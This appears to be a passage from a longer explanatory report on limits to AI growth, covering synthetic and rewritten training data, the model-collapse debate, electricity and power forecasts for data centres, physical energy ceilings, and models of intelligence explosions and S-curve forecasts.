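One approach is to rewrite the web text that developers normally discard, which is most of what they collect, because it is badly written or cluttered. *RePro* (Yu and Xiong, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a billion-parameter model to rewrite such pages, rewarding it for quality and for staying close to the original in meaning, structure and length. It then applied this model to a pool of 72 billion tokens and trained new models on equal parts of good human text and good rewritten text. Scores on 22 tests were 3.7 to 14.5 percent higher than with the human text alone, and the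 human text went two to three times as far. Epoch AI assumes that only 10 to 40 percent of web text is usable, so rescuing the rest could multiply the supply by at most 2.5 to 10 times.

The same researchers went further in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026). Their system, SynPro, also turns passages into other formats. For example, it turns a sentence about the origin of the Delphi method into a question with its answer. Whenever the model in training stops improving, the system retrains its rewriter to focus on what that model has not yet learned. The experiments used models of 400 million to 2 billion parameters, and the main ones gave each model a tenth of the recommended amount of text. Rewriting got 3.4 to 5.2 times as much training value from that text as repeating it did. The 1.1-billion-parameter model averaged 51.7 percent on nine tests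 with repetition and 55.8 percent with rewriting. Training for equally long on fresh human text gave 55.6 percent.

Rewritten text surprisingly matched new text, but some of what the rewriter had learned in its own training may have leaked into its output. The rewriter was a finished model trained on trillions of tokens, while the human text in this experiment came to 2.2 billion. Yu and Xiong tried to prevent leakage with a reward for faithfulness. This worked fairly well, raising the share of reformatted samples that were true to their source from 35 to 96 percent. But a developer at the frontier has no rewriter trained on a thousand times more text than the model it is helping to train, so the gain there could be smaller.

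A different approach is to generate problems whose answers a computer can check. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a program tests each one, and the model then trains on the successes. Code passes if it runs and gives the right output. In mathematics, the program can compare the model's answer with a known one or check a proof written in Lean, a language in which software verifies every step. Villalobos and colleagues point to two early successes from Google DeepMind. AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself, and AlphaGeometry learned to solve geometry problems from synthetic examples alone.

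Synthetic tasks and carefully selected data have become central to training language models. According to Genewein and colleagues, the stages after general pretraining, which often consist of such material, have over the past year begun to match and exceed pretraining in compute. Microsoft AI used this kind of training to reach 97 percent on a mathematics competition. Genewein and colleagues also list hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI generated in a single batch, many with proofs in Lean. Each verified proof gives later models correct mathematics to train on without a person having to write it.

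Ferguson and Levin compare synthetic data to alternative energy. The comparison fits generated problems well, because they replace scarce human text. Rewriting is more like improving recovery from an old oil field, because it still starts from human text.

### The objection from model collapse

The best-known argument against synthetic data is a 2024 paper in *Nature* by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues. They trained successive language models, each on text generated by the previous one. The result was model collapse, in which, as *RAG Collapse* (2026) summarizes it, the models' predictions became concentrated on fewer and fewer options, their responses lost variety, and eventually the text no longer resembled the original.

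*RAG Collapse* illustrates the cause with a die. Ten rolls will include no 2 about 16 percent of the time. A new die weighted to match those ten rolls will never land on 2, and neither will any later die based on its rolls. In text, rare facts and unusual phrasings disappear first.

A bell curve shows how fast this can go. Take a curve with a variance of 1, draw 100 samples from it, fit a new curve to the samples, and repeat. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) simulates chains of this kind. The variance of each new curve is the average squared distance of the samples from their own mean. That mean is the point from which the squared distances are smallest, so the result comes out slightly too low, on average by a factor of 1 − 1/100. After t generations the expected variance is

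0.99^t,

which is about 0.37 after 100 generations. Dividing by 99 instead of 100, the usual statistical correction, keeps the average over many chains at 1, but most individual chains still narrow. Larger samples only slow the process. With 1,000 samples a generation, 90 percent of the variance is left after 100 generations. *A Tale of Tails* (2024) credits Shumailov and colleagues with proving that, for a single bell curve, this sampling error is enough by itself to make the variance vanish.

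Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in the same year that the experiment threw away the old data at every step. If developers add the new data to the old, the error stays bounded. The bell curve can show this too. Consider the error in its mean, and hold the variance at 1 to keep the sum simple. Each batch of 100 samples contributes a random error with a variance of 1/100. When each batch replaces the last, the errors pile up, and after t generations their total is t/100. When the batches accumulate, the newest is only 1/t of the pool, so its error counts for 1/t² as much:

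(1/100) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) < 1.65/100.

After 100 generations, replacing the data makes the error 100 times as large as it was at the start, while adding to the data makes it at most 1.65 times as large.

This is much closer to what developers do, since they keep their old collections and human text doesn't disappear when a model generates more. Later theory has loosened the condition further. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) finds that even if each generation trains only on its predecessor's output, doubling the number of samples each time holds the error to 2/n, compared with 1/n for real data alone, where n is the number of original samples. But the number of samples required grows quickly, reaching about a thousand times the original after ten generations.

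Experiments with language models mostly support Gerstgrasser and colleagues. SynPro closed 79 percent of the gap between training on repeated text and training on fresh text, but only 57 percent when Yu and Xiong discarded its earlier output at each step and kept only the latest. Kim and colleagues had a 300-million-parameter model generate text, then trained a new model of the same size on that text and the original data. The new model outperformed the one that had generated the text. Mixing in real data is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't always prevent collapse, at least in image models. *A Tale of Tails* cites a study in which the image generator Stable Diffusion collapsed after repeated retraining on faces it had generated, even when they made up only 3 percent of the data.

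Keeping the error bounded is also a modest achievement. In the bell-curve example, copying cannot reduce the error below the 1/100 that the original samples gave, because the copies add no information to the fitted curve. Checking answers with a program does add information from outside the model, namely which answers the rules of arithmetic or the behaviour of a computer allow. Suppose a model solves a type of problem correctly one time in ten. If it trains on all its attempts, 90 percent of its training material is wrong, and there is no reason to expect it to improve. If a program removes the wrong attempts first, everything left is correct. This works only if the model sometimes succeeds and the check is reliable.

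General prose has no such test. A program can prevent errors in a rewritten page by comparing it with its source, as SynPro does, but it can't check whether a new essay about the causes of a war is right. Another model can grade the essay, but it may make the same mistakes as the model that wrote it. Genewein and colleagues list the lack of fast, reliable feedback among the main obstacles to further progress.

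For general text, the extensions that work are careful reuse, rewriting, and whatever private material developers can buy. Reuse and rewriting both draw more training value from the same pages, so their gains overlap and should not be multiplied together. At the old rate of growth, they would delay the point at which demand for training text overtakes supply by a few years. Generating new material without limit works only where something other than the model can check the answers, which today means mathematics, code, games and good simulations. In those fields, compute and the supply of worthwhile problems matter more than how much people have written. In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues were unsure whether skill gained there carries over to subjects without such a check, and this is still the weakest point in the case that synthetic data can replace human text.

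## Electricity and physical limits on AI growth

Oil in the ground is a stock that shrinks with every barrel extracted, whereas electricity is a flow, so a power station that supplies one gigawatt this year can do the same next year. A shortage of electricity limits how many AI chips can run at once, and the time it takes to build new supply limits how many chips developers can add each year. These limits can slow growth or hold it level, but they are no reason to expect a peak followed by a decline.

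Computing can grow while the power supply stays the same, because developers can replace old chips with more efficient ones. If efficiency improves by 33 percent a year, roughly the recent pace, a gigawatt supports twice as much computing after two and a half years.

### How training compute becomes gigawatts

While training compute has grown about fourfold a year, the power that the largest runs draw has only a little more than doubled each year. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a report that the Electric Power Research Institute produced with Epoch AI, accounts for the difference with a simple formula:

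growth in power = growth in compute / (growth in run length × growth in chip efficiency)

If compute grows fourfold a year while training runs become 26 percent longer and chips 40 percent more efficient, the power needed grows by a factor of 4 / (1.26 × 1.4) ≈ 2.27 a year. Longer runs reduce the power needed because the same calculation spread over twice the time needs half the power. But the largest runs already take about 100 days, and at 26 percent growth they would take 400 days within six years. Developers have a good reason to limit the length of runs, because one of more than about 15 months would produce a worse model than a run that started later, with better chips and algorithms, and finished at the same time.

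EPRI therefore assumes that run length will grow by only 10 to 20 percent a year. It puts efficiency gains at 33 to 52 percent; the higher figure includes a switch to less precise arithmetic. Under these assumptions, power for the largest run grows about 2.6-fold a year, from roughly 100 megawatts in early 2025 to 1 to 2 gigawatts in 2028 and 4 to 16 gigawatts in 2030.

The power used by the largest AI training runs cannot keep growing 2.6-fold a year for much longer. At that rate, a single run would need about 12 gigawatts in 2030 and about 1,400 gigawatts in 2035, more than the 1,300 gigawatts that all US power stations can generate today. According to EPRI's report, it is uncertain whether even a 10-gigawatt run is feasible by 2030, and its forecast does not model how much power utilities could deliver.

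Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, from 2024, estimates how much power a single company could get for AI training. If current trends continue, the largest training run in 2030 would use 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 5,000 times as much as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose training drew 27 megawatts. Better chips, less precise arithmetic and longer runs would together cut the power required by a factor of 24, to about 6 gigawatts. The study assumes that total US data-centre capacity grows by 15 percent a year, from 40 gigawatts to 90, and that other computing uses 60 of those. If the largest AI company held a third of the remaining 30 gigawatts and used 80 percent of its share for one run, it would have about 8 gigawatts for that run, more than the 6 required.

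A single campus would probably offer only 1 to 5 gigawatts, so a run of 6 would have to link several sites. Google has already trained models across data centres in different metropolitan areas. The study also estimated how large a run three other constraints would allow:

| Constraint | Largest feasible run by 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
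| Training data, including images and video | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays in passing signals between chips | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI concluded that the trend could probably continue to 2030 and that power was likely to be the first constraint to limit it. The ranges of its estimates for the different constraints overlap so much that their order is uncertain.

### The forecasts against the 2026 record

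EPRI estimated in 2025 that the world had about 10 gigawatts of AI data centre capacity, half of it in the United States. Extrapolating from chip sales and company spending gave a total of more than 100 gigawatts by 2030. Even if growth in spending nearly stopped, the total would reach 60 gigawatts.

The International Energy Agency reported in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (April 2026) that data centres of all kinds used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average of 55 gigawatts. It projects that they will use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, about 3 percent of world demand, and that AI-focused sites will triple their consumption over those five years. Consumption at the AI-focused sites would then grow by about 25 percent a year, half the rate of 2025.

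The agency's reason is that supply chains cannot keep up. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, new transmission lines, memory chips and advanced chip packaging as bottlenecks, on a timeline of two to six years. A data centre that joins a long queue in late 2026 will not open before 2030.

US forecasts have risen, however. EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026) projects that data centres will use 9 to 17 percent of US electricity in 2030, up from 4 to 5 percent now. Its range for 2030 demand is 60 percent higher than in the institute's previous scenarios. The low end includes only most of the sites already under construction and a quarter of those in advanced planning, according to EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026). So the share should roughly double even if most announced projects fail.

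Construction so far supports the higher forecasts. Satellite images show that the capacity of specialized AI data centres more than tripled in 18 months, which is slightly more than doubling each year. The big technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, and the IEA expects them to spend 75 percent more in 2026, whereas EPRI's extrapolation of spending assumed 40 percent growth. According to the IEA (2025), the largest data centre under construction would use as much electricity as 2 million households, and the largest announced would use as much as 5 million. At average US household consumption, that is about 2.3 and 6 gigawatts, enough for the runs that EPRI predicted for 2028.

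Many US data centre developers plan to generate their own power from natural gas rather than wait for a grid connection. The IEA thinks 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas plants may supply data centres by 2030, but only about a fifth of the US projects have begun clearing land or building. A site without a grid connection needs 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than its demand, to cover breakdowns and sudden swings in load. Orders for gas turbines rose 70 percent in 2025, so developers who avoid the wait for a grid connection often have to wait for turbines. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips require, is likely to last until at least the end of 2027 and may hold back some projects before electricity does.

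### Whether power is a limit or a cost

Power is cheap compared with the chips that use it, so a company that can afford the chips can afford the electricity. Epoch AI compared the costs for Nvidia's H100, which sells for about $30,000 and draws 1.7 kilowatts with its supporting equipment. Building enough gas-fired capacity for one chip, with carbon capture, costs up to $4,000, and running it adds about $2,000. A developer that had to pay for all its own power stations would therefore spend 20 percent more on hardware. By 2030 the figure would be about 40 percent, because the price of computing is falling faster than its energy use.

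But even with enough money, expanding the power supply substantially takes three to five years from the decision, according to Epoch AI, while a US transmission line takes about ten years and often meets political opposition. The study assumed that supply would grow no faster than utilities and analysts had forecast. Its two findings are compatible because power is close to a hard limit over a year or two but mainly a cost over five years or more, unless governments or local residents block construction.

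A developer could also serve fewer users to give its largest training run more power without increasing its total supply, though it would lose revenue. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* estimates that training, experiments and serving users each take about a third of AI's electricity.

The claim that oil depletion itself will halt AI has little support. Data centres run on electricity, and oil generates very little of the world's supply. The IEA expects renewables and natural gas to lead in meeting data centres' growing demand. Gas is finite too, but the current shortage is of turbines and pipelines. An oil shock could still make construction more expensive.

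### How long growth could continue before it met a physical limit

A longer-term argument ignores turbines and permits and asks when growth would reach a limit set by physics. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, calculate the time as

t = ln(limit / present use) / g,

where g is the continuous annual growth rate. The world uses about 20 terawatts of energy, and about 170,000 terawatts of sunlight reach Earth. The ratio is 8,500, and its natural logarithm is about 9.05. Dividing by g gives roughly 300 years at 3 percent growth, 60 years at 15 percent and 30 years at 30 percent. Their formulas for other limits give similarly short times:

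| Limit | Years at 3% | Years at 15% | Years at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sunlight reaching Earth | 302 | 60 | 30 |
| Waste heat that would make Earth as hot as boiling water | 333 | 67 | 33 |
| Deuterium, a fusion fuel, in the oceans | 681 | 147 | 76 |
| The Sun's entire output | 1,019 | 204 | 102 |

Deuterium is the only one of these limits that is a stock. The oceans hold more than twenty million times as much energy in deuterium as remains in coal, oil, gas and uranium combined, but it would last less than 150 years if consumption grew 15 percent a year. As with oil and text, the size of the limit matters little, because a limit ten times larger adds only 2.3/g years, where g is the annual growth rate, or about 15 years at 15 percent growth.

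In practice, the heat limit would arrive much sooner than the table suggests. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. Waste heat equal to 1 percent of the sunlight Earth absorbs would warm the planet by roughly 0.7°C, before climate feedbacks. Producing that much heat would take about 60 times present energy use, which 15 percent growth would reach in 27 years. Fusion and fossil fuels add heat, but solar panels largely avoid the problem because they use energy that was already reaching Earth.

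The arithmetic is sound, but the assumed growth rate is weak. The headline calculation applies 15 percent annual growth to all energy use from the first day, but that rate comes from the recent growth of data-centre capacity. World energy use grew by only 2.1 percent a year from 1964 to 2024. Nachtrieb and Smith also attribute 1.5 percent of the world's electricity use in 2024 to AI, but that was the share of all data centres, as The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025) reports. Data centres used an average of 0.055 terawatts in 2025. At 15 percent annual growth, they would take about 100 years, not 60, to reach 170,000 terawatts. The paper's simulation does grow AI at 15 percent and everything else at 2 percent, and it has solar panels covering Earth's surface by about 2100.

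Nachtrieb and Smith accept that growth may slow long before it reaches these limits. They mention higher electricity prices, more efficient hardware and the shortage of training text. Their calculation shows that 15 percent growth in energy use cannot continue for centuries, but it has very little bearing on AI in the next two decades.

### Replies from theorists of explosive growth

Explosive growth usually means an economy that grows by 30 percent a year or more. Theorists of explosive growth agree that there is a ceiling but argue that it is very high. If energy use could increase 8,500-fold, or about 13 doublings, an economy that needed 30 percent more energy every year could grow for three decades before reaching the limit, and would be transformed by then.

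The physical version of their case depends on machines that build more machines. US manufacturing produces each year about half the value of its factories and equipment. If all of that output went into more of the same, the stock could double in about two years, and good direction by AI might cut this to one. Production also gets cheaper with experience. Suppose the doubling time starts at one year and halves after every three doublings. The total time is then

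3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … years,

which never exceeds 6, however many doublings take place. Something must stop this, since no factory can copy itself in a second. Animals suggest a rough lower limit, because fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. Energy would not be the immediate obstacle: 5 percent of the sunlight reaching Earth could run 100 trillion robots that used as little power as a human body.

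This estimate is speculative, and an average for manufacturing doesn't reflect the slowest parts of the system. Factories also need mines, power lines and transformers, and a shortage of one component can delay everything else, as today's waiting lists for grid equipment show. Such delays could keep physical growth far below the ceiling for a long time.

Another reply is that AI can become more useful without using more energy. The IEA reports that the energy required for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. But AI-focused data centres still used 50 percent more electricity in 2025, because people used AI more and moved to tasks such as making video, which can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short text answer. EPRI warns that when power is scarce, better chips may lead developers to train larger models instead of using less electricity. Efficiency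 therefore allows more AI to run on a given power supply, but it does not reliably reduce electricity demand.

Better software is the most serious challenge to the energy argument. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI ability caused by AI systems improving AI, and on paper it can happen with a fixed number of chips. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains a model by Tom Davidson and colleagues in which the amount of AI research labour is compute (C) times software efficiency (A). Efficiency then improves at the rate

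dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β),

where δ is the productivity of each researcher, λ is the benefit of having more of them at work at once, and β is how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If λ is greater than β, the exponent on A is above 1 and efficiency grows faster than exponentially, even when C and the electricity behind it never change. The equation then reaches infinity on a definite date.

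Ord doubts that anything like this last step would happen. Each round of improvement takes time, which he calls the generation time. Revising the software around a model takes seconds, improving pretraining takes months, and replacing the machines that print chips takes decades. Infinite growth by a fixed date requires infinitely many rounds, so the generation time would have to shrink towards zero. Ord thinks it would reach a minimum first. Growth would accelerate while AI took over research from people, settle into a fast exponential at machine speed, and then level off. Chips, algorithms, training data or the growing complexity of the system could each be the limit.

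Ord models the levelling off with dA/dt = kA − kA²/K, the logistic formula from the oil literature with K in place of ultimate recovery. He does not estimate K. If K is many times today's level, the plateau offers little reassurance, and Ord points out that even a steady tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of research into a year.

### Fitting S-curves to AI development

Some forecasters have tried to estimate the limit of AI growth from past data. In *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025) counted well-known AI systems from 1950 to 2023 and fitted the running total with three overlapping logistic curves, one for each wave of AI research. The combined curve had an R² (a measure of fit in which 1 is perfect) of 0.9996, against 0.945 for an exponential. According to this model, the current wave grew fastest in 2024 and will fade between 2035 and 2040 unless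 a fundamental breakthrough starts another. A similar fit to the number of AI papers gave similar dates. Jin and colleagues conclude that a technological singularity, in which AI far surpasses people and improves explosively, will not come soon.

The end date follows directly from the fitted midpoint and width of the curve, and the data cannot determine these well. Long before its midpoint M, a logistic curve with ceiling a and width w is almost the same as an exponential:

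a / (1 + e^(−(t − M)/w)) ≈ a × e^((t − M)/w).

Early in a logistic curve, doubling the ceiling and moving the midpoint later by w × ln 2, where w is the curve's width, barely changes the values. The fit to AI systems gives the current wave a ceiling of 1,665 systems, a midpoint in mid-2024 and a width of 4.33 years. A curve with twice that ceiling and a midpoint three years later is only 5 percent higher in 2015 but 26 percent higher in 2023. The data therefore contain some information about the ceiling, but it comes from the last few years and depends on the assumption that growth will slow in a mirror image of its rise.

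The paper's other results suggest that the estimate is fragile. Separate fits for universities, companies and collaborations between them put the fastest growth in 2017, 2022 and 2021 respectively, all earlier than the year given by the fit for the total. Their ceilings for the current wave add up to about 1,190 systems, far below the total's 1,665, and developers outside these groups would have to account for the difference.

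Counts of systems and papers measure activity rather than capability, since a single new system can be far more capable than many old ones. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index was still ahead of its trend more than two years after the supposed midpoint. That does not rule out an eventual plateau. Ord shows that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion without already knowing the form of the growth equation. The same is true of a ceiling that growth has not yet approached.
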